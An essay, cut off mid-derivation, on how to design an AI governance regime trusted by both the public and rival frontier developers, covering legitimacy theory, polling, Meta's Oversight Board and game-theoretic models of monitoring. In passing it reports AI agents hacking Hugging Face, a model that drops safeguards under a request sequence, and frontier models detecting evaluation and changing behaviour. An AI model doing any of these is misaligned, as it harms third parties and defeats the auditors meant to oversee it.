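# Designing an AI governance regime that both the public and rival developers can trust

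## What the public and rival developers each ask of a regime

An AI governance regime consists of the rules, bodies, inspections and sanctions that constrain the companies building AI systems. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, a regime usually involves auditors, which are outside organisations that check a developer's systems, practices or claims. Whether the regime rests on law or voluntary agreement, the public has to believe what the auditors report, since almost nobody outside the industry can examine a frontier model themselves. The developers have to let the auditors in and follow the rules while competing with one another for customers, staff and investment.

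Suppose an auditor testing an unreleased model finds that a certain sequence of requests makes it drop its safeguards and help with breaking into computer networks. The auditor traces the fault to an unusual step in the developer's training process. People outside the company have an interest in knowing about this, but a bare statement that the auditor found a serious problem and the developer fixed it would give them no evidence to check. A full account would include the evidence, but it would also describe the training step, which may be very valuable to the company's rivals. The rivals have another reason to follow the case, because each must decide whether to give the same auditor access to its own work.

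Companies and evaluators were arguing over much the same thing in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff might carry those secrets to competitors. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The underlying difficulty, according to another source, is that the material a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same material a reader needs to judge the risk.

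Auditors face this pressure even when they control their own conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two organisations said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

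That incident is part of why the question became pressing in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, and then OpenAI, endorsed outside assessments that the companies could not edit, and Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed the same month, listed independent evaluation among its four measures but did not specify how to carry it out. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Possible stock-market flotations at trillion-dollar valuations also meant that a leaked secret or a damaging finding would be very expensive.

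### Belief, acceptance and the right to rule

Credibility is outsiders' belief that a regime's findings are true and that its officials apply its rules. Acceptance is a developer's willingness to join, give access and comply, because it expects fair treatment and expects the rules to bind its rivals too. A regime can have either one without the other, since companies may accept an auditor whom nobody believes or all refuse access to an investigator whom the public believes.

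Public trust and rival developers' trust both depend heavily on the regulator's independence, meaning freedom from control by politicians or the companies it oversees, whether through appointment, removal, pay or access. Without independence, the regulator risks capture, which means favouring the interests of the companies it regulates, or of some of them over the rest. The public mostly worries that a regulator will be too lenient with the whole industry, while a small developer has more reason to worry that it will turn the largest company's practices into rules for everyone.

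Legitimacy can mean either the belief that a body has the right to make and apply its rules or the justified claim that it does. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) draw this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which discusses bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose right to rule people constantly dispute. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Good publicity can therefore give an institution sociological legitimacy even if it lacks normative legitimacy.

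On this account, the right to rule requires moral justification for making rules and penalizing those who break them. The people under the rules must also have "content-independent" reasons to comply, which hold whether or not they think a particular rule is good. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason, even for a rule she finds silly. The second requirement is the demanding one for a developer, because it must comply even when auditors tell it to hold back a model and its own engineers think the auditors are wrong.

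In *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of research on organisations, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy: pragmatic, based on the audience's self-interest; moral, based on moral approval; and cognitive, based on a sense that the body is simply part of how things are. Developers will probably join an AI regime for pragmatic reasons at first, such as reducing conflict with government or slowing a competitor. Buchanan and Keohane gave reasons to distrust such support, since a party's interests change with its circumstances, while moral commitments can sustain an institution through those changes. They also pointed out that parties can agree that an institution is needed but prefer different designs because their interests differ, so rival AI companies could all want an overseer and still fail to agree on one.

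People also need to base their belief on something about the body itself. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in deciding, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the problem. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) sets out these terms and adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. In the example of the flawed model, input concerns who sits on the panel that decides about publication, throughput concerns whether the panel hears the developer and explains itself to everyone else, and output concerns whether dangerous models get fixed before release.

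Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely mainly on output for its legitimacy, because it lacked the collective identity that would sustain input. A private AI standards body has no electorate, but it cannot easily rely on output either, because its best results are disasters that do not happen, and outsiders cannot easily tell an averted disaster from a false alarm. It therefore has to rely more on procedure. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argued that procedure is indispensable to legitimacy but no substitute for input or output. An overseer that missed a catastrophe would not be forgiven because it had followed its procedures.

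### Black's legitimacy dilemma

In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) defines a regulator as legitimate when both the people it seeks to govern and the people on whose behalf it claims to govern perceive it as having a right to govern. In AI, these are the developers and the public. Black also asks what happens when the two groups want different things. She writes mainly about regulators without state power, for whom legitimacy matters most because they have to persuade firms to change their behaviour and cannot fall back on law.

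Black called the groups that make these judgements legitimacy communities, and argued that their demands may be directly opposed. The regulator then faces a legitimacy dilemma, because the steps that would win over one community would lose it the support of another. The clearest example is the choice of who sits on the governing body. A body often needs decision-makers who come from the firms it regulates or have deep technical expertise to satisfy those firms, but it needs a much broader membership to satisfy civil society groups and governments. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from well-managed forests, tries to balance these demands by dividing its members into social, environmental and economic chambers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which oversees the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership, structures and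 procedures to try to answer different critics. Black, drawing on a study by Koppell, reports that it ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes.

A regime can also give up penalties to gain support. The Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither would accept its blacklists of non-compliant countries, so it dropped the blacklists. Black also doubted that one form of accountability can replace another. An audit may reassure people concerned about an organisation's performance, but it does little for those who question the source of its authority. Outside evaluation of AI models, however skilled, addresses only concerns about performance.

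Black hypothesized that a regulator facing competing demands is more likely to resist a community on which it depends little, which has few means of coercing it, and whose demands would restrict its freedom to act. If that is right, the public is likely to fare poorly under a voluntary AI regime. The overseer needs the developers for access to the models, and perhaps for money, while the public can press it only indirectly. It would probably gradually side with the developers even if everybody on its staff were honest. Black acknowledged, however, that the hypothesis had little evidence behind it at the time, since there was very little sustained research on how non-governmental regulators respond to competing demands.

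The forestry case also suggests a partial solution. Consumers support the FSC on moral grounds and buy accordingly, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply with it. AI developers could gain a similar reason to comply if customers, insurers or governments paid more for models that had passed a credible inspection.

### Carpenter on the reputation of the FDA

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2007), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a more hopeful picture of a regulator with many audiences. No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the agency has declared it safe and effective. Carpenter traced much of the agency's power to a reputation that "inspires praise and fear". The public sees it as a protector of patients. It is also known for scientific accuracy, and its officials often present a fiercer image to drug companies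 and physicians, as the police of the health care system.

Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that the most vivid event in the making of this reputation was FDA officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide on to the US market. In Europe and Australia, where companies did sell it, the drug left thousands of children with irreversible birth defects. A refusal like that can impress patients, scientists and drug companies at once. If competence earns respect from everybody in this way, Black's dilemma is less general than it looks.

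The FDA's experience may carry over to AI only in part. Kelsey's decision was easy to appreciate afterwards because other countries had approved thalidomide and seen the harm. An AI overseer that blocks a release will seldom have such clear evidence that it was right. The FDA also had legal power over access to the world's largest drug market, so companies had to deal with it. Carpenter described power and reputation as reinforcing each other, which makes it hard to say how much a body without a veto could achieve through competence alone.

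Competence is also hard to show. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements on a scale from strong to failing, and judged the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices strong on accountability and adequate on legitimacy. Most of those devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. Rost noted that recent frontier models can detect evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so even an auditor with full access may reach the wrong conclusion. Legitimacy was among the qualities most consistently under strain across the six arrangements. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost acknowledged that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

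A reputation for vigilance also has drawbacks. *Drug Kingpin*, Issues in Science and Technology's critical review of Carpenter's book, argued that regulators who guard their good name will go to any length to avoid approving something potentially harmful, and so delay or reject useful products, from vaccines to painkillers. They have this incentive because the victims of a bad approval are usually easier to identify than the victims of a slow one. Carpenter acknowledged that patients may die waiting for an effective drug. The vigilance that pleases the public can therefore look to a company like delay for the regulator's own benefit, which is another instance of Black's dilemma. By 2010, Carpenter thought that the public still trusted the FDA on the whole, but less than it once had.

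### The demands side by side

The table's conflicts over seats and speed come from Black, who contrasted the demand for fair procedure with the demand for quick decisions. The conflict over secrecy and the companies' differences over reports come from the Reuters account. The other entries follow from each party's position.

| Matter | What the public asks | What developers ask | How the demands fit |
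|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Auditors who can find real dangers | Auditors who understand the system and raise few false alarms | Agreement |
| Consistency | The same standard for a celebrated product as for an obscure one | Rules that a company can plan around | Agreement |
| No favourites | No leniency for companies with powerful friends | No leniency for a rival | Agreement |
| Secrecy | Findings, with enough evidence to check them | Nothing that a rival could copy | Conflict |
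| Seats | A membership well beyond the industry | Members with technical knowledge, preferably from the industry | Conflict |
| Speed | Prompt warnings and unhurried approvals | Prompt approvals, and a full hearing before any accusation | Conflict |
| Penalties | Visible, and heavy enough to hurt | Predictable, open to appeal and equal for all competitors | Conflict |
| Cost of inspection | Coverage of every dangerous model | Small companies want exemptions; large ones want their challengers to pay too | Developers disagree |
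| Halting a release | A halt whenever the danger is serious | The leader fears losing its lead; those behind gain time to catch up | Developers disagree |
| Control of reports | Auditors who decide what to publish | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by evaluators new to it; OpenAI says it redacts confidential material | Developers disagree |

Every company objects to favouritism towards others, but few would turn it down for themselves, so the agreement against favouritism is weaker than it looks. Developers can sincerely share a preference for a neutral body over one that a competitor controls, but the strength of that preference depends on how likely each developer thinks it is to end up in control itself.

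Because developers disagree with one another, "industry support" is a poor measure of whether they accept a regime. If the three largest companies endorse a rule that costs each of them a trivial sum but would force a smaller company to close, only those three have accepted the regime. The public might welcome the rule because it would bring every dangerous model under inspection, or might suspect that the large companies backed it to protect themselves from competition. Either way, the smaller company has no reason to open its systems voluntarily.

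This suggests two tests for any part of a regime, such as a board, an auditor's contract or a fine: whether a sceptical outsider would trust it, and whether the developer it favours least would still accept it. The outsider has to be sceptical because a trusting one would believe in a badly designed body as readily as a good one, so their trust would not be evidence that the body deserved it. Which developer is least favoured depends on the part. It is probably the company with the most valuable unpublished methods under a rule on publication, the smallest company under a flat inspection fee, and the company in the lead under a halt on releases. In the case of the flawed model, publishing everything would satisfy the sceptic but drive the developer away. The developer would stay if only a summary it had approved were published, but that would not convince the sceptic.

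## What makes the public believe an overseer

Most Americans want somebody to oversee advanced AI, but they agree much less about who it should be. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from a standing panel at RAND, a policy research institute, conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it was that a responsible entity, such as the government or a nonprofit, monitor and oversee the most capable systems. Ten was the rating given by 48%, and 78% gave six or more.

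Respondents then answered the question "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They could pick one of six arrangements (the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, or no oversight) or "none of the above". More people chose "none of the above" than any single arrangement. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

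Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. It could equally mean that people considered the list and trusted nobody on it, which would be a much worse result for anyone designing a regime. The question is also about managing and operating an AI system, which is a different job from inspecting it. Someone might trust a partnership of companies and government to run a powerful model and still want a separate body to check on them. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier to answer than an abstract question about governance, but it makes the survey weaker evidence about overseers than about operators.

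In the survey, these choices were also related to people's other views. A multinomial logit, a type of regression, was used to estimate the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above". Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership (a coefficient of 0.208, and e^0.208 ≈ 1.23), about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. It made no significant difference for public-private partnerships. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

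Support for multinational bodies may be fragile. *AI Governance*, a survey report by the nonprofit Fathom, reports that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across most tasks) drops sharply when the question states that the United States would give up some control.

### Polls on experts, government and companies

When pollsters ask more directly about oversight, people usually put independent experts first. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey almost 52,000 people. Fathom (2025) asked people whom they trust to govern AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people picked up to three bodies from a list. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), they chose only between the government and one company.

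| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Trust to govern AI | 56% | 35% (federal) | 50% (tech companies) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Trusted more to determine whether a model is safe | Not an option | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
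| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Three entities most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |

The ranking of institutions is more informative than the percentages. Trust in companies ranges from 14% to 50% across surveys, and a shift in public opinion probably does not explain the gap, since the 15% and 50% figures both date from 2025. The wording of the questions may explain some of it. "Tech companies" may remind people of firms whose products they use every day, and "govern" is vaguer than "make decisions". Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but its results are unflattering to it, since AI companies ranked last among the institutions in its survey.

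Wording affects support for regulation too, though less dramatically. In June, the AI Policy Institute put eight versions of a question about federal oversight to 1,007 likely voters (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. Voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Oversight had majority support in every version, though the exact numbers deserve some caution because the sample came from an opt-in online panel.

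People seem to want the government to require oversight of AI but have little faith that it will do the job well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In October, after the White House Accord was signed, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) that the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves.

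Public opinion seems to favor a body of independent experts with legal backing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, although its poll offered no neutral answer.

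However, none of these questions specified what would make the experts independent. Respondents could have imagined university scientists with no stake in the result, while an actual auditor might depend on the company for access or on the industry for money. Not everyone sees scientists as neutral, either. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, even though opinion on AI itself was not polarized.

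A body that companies design for themselves would start at a disadvantage. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, only 9% of people thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. A small developer might have a similar worry about SAFA, so a design that protected small companies from large ones might reassure both small developers and the sceptical public.

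Respondents to Anthropic's survey also wanted consequences. Asked for the three measures that would best ensure AI served humanity, 47% included legal liability for harm and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. People can trust experts more than anyone else and still think that experts' reports will not be enough.

### Experiments on fair procedure and openness

Polls measure what people think of a type of institution before it has done anything, but experiments can study how people react when it makes a decision they dislike. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experimenter set work goals for students. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the decision, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward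 still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, so people apparently value a hearing partly for its own sake.

In a large set of experiments, some using hypothetical cases and some in real settings, Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Lindholm found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that whether they liked the outcome mattered far more (*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, 2019). In a field experiment with Swedish school students, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson compared ways of making a decision and found that personal involvement did most to make it seem legitimate (*Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?*, 2012). An AI overseer cannot involve millions of people personally, and a few public seats on its board would give most of them representation at best.

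In most of these experiments, the people judging the procedure were also the people affected by the decision. When an overseer blocks the release of a model, the decision affects the developer more directly than the public. A hearing might soften the developer's reaction, but the stakes are far higher than a student's work goal, so the result will probably matter more to the developer than being heard. Members of the public mostly watch from outside and need some other way to tell whether the hearing was fair.

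Openness is the usual way to seek public trust in an overseer, but its effects are less simple than its supporters tend to assume. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and Gilljam gave people written scenarios about decisions in schools. Opening up the process could increase acceptance, but decision-makers who met behind closed doors and then carefully justified their decision usually did just as well. Full openness did better only when the discussion people saw was close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation. People who watch an AI oversight board bargain over a safety threshold may well think less of the board.

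More disclosure can also reduce trust. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's work and software adjusted the grades to correct for bias. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how the adjustment worked. When the explanation included the raw grades, the gain in trust disappeared, presumably because the raw grades gave disappointed students grounds to dispute their grades.

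The experiments don't justify withholding raw evidence, though they suggest that an overseer could often win the public's belief by publishing only well-written reasons. Trust that disappears when people see the evidence may have been misplaced to begin with. The experiments measured whether people accepted a decision, and a dishonest overseer could also hold polite hearings and write persuasive explanations.

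### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the best-known attempt by a technology company to gain credibility by giving up some of its power. The Board hears appeals about what Facebook and Meta's other platforms allow people to post. Space Mart's *Zuckerberg* (2019), a news-agency report on the Board's charter, describes how chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had called for a kind of supreme court for content. Users could appeal a decision first to the company and then to the Board, whose ruling would bind the company even if Zuckerberg disagreed.

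Meta funds the Oversight Board through an independent trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. This makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting the budget. But the Board still depends on Meta, which is the trust's only contributor and will eventually have to decide whether to put in more. Meta also chose many of the first members, though the Board now does its own recruiting.

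The Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its recommendations are only advice. In 2023, the Board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta followed the Board's order to take the video down but refused its recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. In an earlier case, the Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension, imposed after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to its having no time limit. Meta then set a term of two years.

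Meta has generally obeyed its Oversight Board on individual posts but has followed the Board's policy advice only when it chose to. The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The Board also cannot block or reverse major policy changes. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily.

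Critics had expected something like this. In 2020 a group of academics, journalists and campaigners set up the Real Facebook Oversight Board, partly because they thought the official one had too narrow a remit and was starting too late for that year's US election. The official Board's defenders are mainly insiders. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member, argues that relying on Meta's money has not compromised the Board's independence, and that binding rulings have made the company correct its mistakes. In one recent case, Meta restored an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overruled its removal. A Board committee also tracks and publishes its assessment of how Meta responds to each recommendation, so the company at least risks public criticism if it ignores the advice.

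The same founding member acknowledges the faults and proposes that an AI equivalent choose its own members, draw money from an industry-wide fund, and have binding authority. It should also be able to act before harm occurs, since a body that only hears individual cases afterwards would be too slow for AI. These changes are sensible, but they would also make the body much harder for a company to accept. A developer made to delay a frontier model could lose a lead over its rivals, whereas Meta loses almost nothing when it has to restore a video.

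It is hard to tell whether the Board made Meta any more credible. In Verasight's survey, 16% of people thought social media companies did more good than harm and 51% thought the reverse, a worse balance than AI companies received. The question covered the whole industry and did not mention the Board, and opinion might have been even worse without the Board. Still, the result gives little encouragement to an AI company hoping a similar board would restore its reputation. The Board has also never had to persuade competing companies that it would treat them equally, because it oversees only Meta.

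### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to the phrase "restore its reputation". In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, she argued that the aim should be to trust people and institutions that are trustworthy and withhold trust from those that are not, rather than to increase trust overall. Trust is valuable only when people place it well, and the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less.

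O'Neill treats trustworthiness as competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. Parents can sensibly trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A poll on whether people trust "AI companies" or "the government" collects a single answer about many tasks, so even an accurate figure would not show whether the trust was well placed.

On O'Neill's view, an institution cannot make others trust it and should not try to, but it can become trustworthy and then give people usable evidence that it is. Releasing information is not enough, because people can be overwhelmed by material they cannot sort or check. O'Neill also warned that people may write less honestly when they know that everything they write will become public. It helps if people can check claims and question those who make them, and it helps further if the institution accepts some risk to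 itself, as a shop does when it promises to take back unwanted goods.

An AI overseer could therefore publish specific evidence about itself rather than simply publish a great deal. It could examine models in which an outside team had deliberately hidden faults, and publish how many it found. This would provide evidence of its competence without depending on a disaster, and a good score would be convincing partly because a poor one would embarrass the overseer. It could also publish who pays it and how often it has reversed its own conclusions.

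Companies sometimes offer a different kind of evidence. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a glossy marketing campaign as a way to win back trust and said that curing cancer would work. His view is close to O'Neill's in preferring performance to publicity. But a cure would show that the company's models were useful, not that the company was honest about their dangers.

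O'Neill's distinction matters in practice because people sometimes trust an overseer that doesn't deserve it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Madoff's business several times without discovering the fraud, and its inspector general reported in 2009 that Madoff had cited those examinations to reassure hesitant investors. The regulator's credibility therefore helped him deceive them. A respected AI auditor that could not detect a model's hidden behaviour might do similar damage, because customers would take more risks with an approved model than with an unexamined one.

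The opposite failure occurred in Britain, where many parents did not believe health officials who deserved to be believed about the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and others, since retracted, suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Officials said the vaccine was safe, and large studies supported them, but the share of young children in England who received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04.

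That case exposes a weakness in O'Neill's position, or at least in a simple version of it. An overseer whose warnings work only if people act on them must be trusted as well as trustworthy. Most people rely on doctors, journalists, academics and friends to judge the evidence for them. So an overseer probably needs to make its evidence usable by several groups that dislike one another, such as university researchers, consumer organisations and competing developers. If rivals with a motive to find fault checked a finding and found none, a sceptical member of the public would have good reason to believe it without reading a technical report.

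### Stated trust and the first scandal

O'Neill also pointed out that people often keep relying on institutions they say they distrust. Something similar is true of AI. One Georgia voter told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she used ChatGPT to plan a trip abroad, but she worried about the information it had about her and wanted both government and companies to be accountable. Her use of ChatGPT is poor evidence that she trusts its maker, and what she tells a pollster may not predict which warnings she would heed.

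Predictions are even harder for a body that does not yet exist. In the Verasight survey, 56% of people said they were not familiar enough with the situation to choose between the government and Anthropic on a model's safety. When pollsters do not offer that answer, many of these people will presumably choose another. Their choice may reflect a liking for words such as "independent" and "expert", and it could change once the body had a chair, a budget and a list of donors.

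Trust in existing institutions changes. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. During that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The national figure rose only five points, from 62% to 67%, because the two shifts partly offset each other. An overseer could likewise keep a steady average rating while losing the trust of half the country.

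None of these polls measured how public trust would change after an overseer approved a model that then caused serious harm. Researchers could estimate this by describing such a failure to some respondents and not to others, and by varying whether the overseer admitted its mistake or an outsider exposed it. But respondents would still be reacting to a description of an invented body, so a better test would be to ask the same people about a real overseer every few months, starting before its first failure. Trust may already be low when that failure happens. In Anthropic's survey, fewer than half of Americans trusted even independent experts to make decisions about AI.

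## How rivals can make commitments to one another

A developer can believe that the whole industry should slow down and still refuse to go first. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One signer, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, said that nobody was willing to stop alone, so the companies had to coordinate (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

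When a company slows down, everybody shares the benefit, but only that company risks losing customers and researchers to a rival that keeps going. The rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument could be right even though it suits a company that would rather not pause.

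### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers each promise to spend three months testing a new model before they start training a larger one. Either could cheat by secretly starting early. Whether the agreement can last depends on what each would do if it were certain the other would comply.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would cheat on a safety agreement even if its rival kept its word, because it values a head start more than a safer industry. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the labs' situation to this game. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, the developer values the safer industry more, so it would comply unless it feared that its rival would cheat. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one developer.

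| | Both comply | It cheats, rival complies | Both cheat | It complies, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply. Complying earns it 4p on average in both games. In the assurance game, cheating earns 3p + (1 − p), so complying is better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns 5p + (1 − p), which equals 4p + 1, so cheating is better however confident the developer is that its rival will comply.

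A developer in an assurance game needs evidence about its rivals, such as an auditor's report that they are doing the promised tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would learn from the same report only that it could get ahead by cheating. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a regime that only shares information among them will fail.

It's hard to tell from public statements which game AI developers are in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, since it would be better off if everyone slowed than if no one did, and best off if only its rivals did. Elon Musk's response to Amodei's call for a slower pace was more revealing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new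 capabilities from the public. Rivals can see a product launch but can't easily see research, so holding back releases while research continues is roughly what one would expect from companies that comply only where others are watching.

Amodei thinks restraint benefits developers more than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, then take much more interest in the practice. If good conduct attracts staff and customers, a developer gains less by cheating, and a prisoner's dilemma may turn into an assurance game. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever fits its culture. The effect is also probably strongest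 for practices that are easy to adopt. A company can copy a rival's risk report to please recruits, but months of delay are a much larger sacrifice.

The companies may also have different incentives. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. An agreement that preserves the current ranking is worth more to the leader than to a developer in fourth place. Even if the leader needed only reassurance that the others would comply, the fourth-place developer might still be tempted to cheat.

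### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Developers would face the choice between complying and cheating repeatedly. This helps, because a developer that cheats today risks losing everyone's cooperation later. A simple model shows how good the monitoring has to be. It follows one developer that is thinking of cheating while all the others comply, and uses five quantities:

- R is what the developer earns per period if everyone complies.
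- T is what it earns per period while it cheats and nobody has caught it.
- P is what it earns per period after the agreement collapses and everyone races again.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of earning 1 in the next period.
- q is the chance per period that monitors catch a cheater, with the consequences starting in the next period.

Cheating for one period gains the developer T − R. With probability q, the monitors catch it, the agreement collapses for good, and the developer loses R − P in every later period. A loss of 1 in every period from the next one onward is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), today. The expected loss is therefore q·(R − P)·d/(1 − d), and complying pays if this is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives:

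d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to cheat until somebody catches it, because it faces the same choice in every period. With R = 4 and P = 1, the smallest sufficient values of q are as follows.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Discount factor (d) | Smallest q that makes complying pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.33 |

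When the temptation to cheat (T) is small, monitors can deter a developer from cheating with only about a one-in-twelve chance of catching it in each period. When T is 10, they need a one-in-two chance. If the developer also cares less about the future, the required probability rises above 1, which is impossible, so monitoring alone cannot sustain the agreement, however much access the auditors have.

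These payoffs are invented, so the thresholds are not estimates for real companies. But the model suggests when an agreement would be most fragile. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If so, a secret head start could compound, which would raise T. A developer that expected someone to win the race within a year would also care little about cooperation after that, which would lower d. The agreement would then be hardest to keep just when its supporters most wanted it, which is a good reason to make one early.

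A penalty can make up for weak monitoring. If a cheater has to pay F once the monitors catch it, the left side of the condition grows by (1 − d)·d·q·F. When T is 10, d is 0.6 and monitors have a 50% chance of catching the cheater (q = 0.5), the condition becomes 0.9 + 0.12F ≥ 2.4. F must then be at least 12.5, a little over three periods of an honest developer's earnings. If the chance were only 10% (q = 0.1), F would have to be at least 92.5. Punishment can replace detection only to a limited extent, because a company cannot pay more than it has and somebody must have the power to collect the penalty.

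### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is probably false accusation. Monitors might mistake an ordinary experiment for the start of a forbidden training run. Suppose that in each period they wrongly find a violation with probability f even though everyone is complying, and that the agreement then collapses just as if someone had cheated. If q is now the chance that they accuse an actual cheater, the condition becomes:

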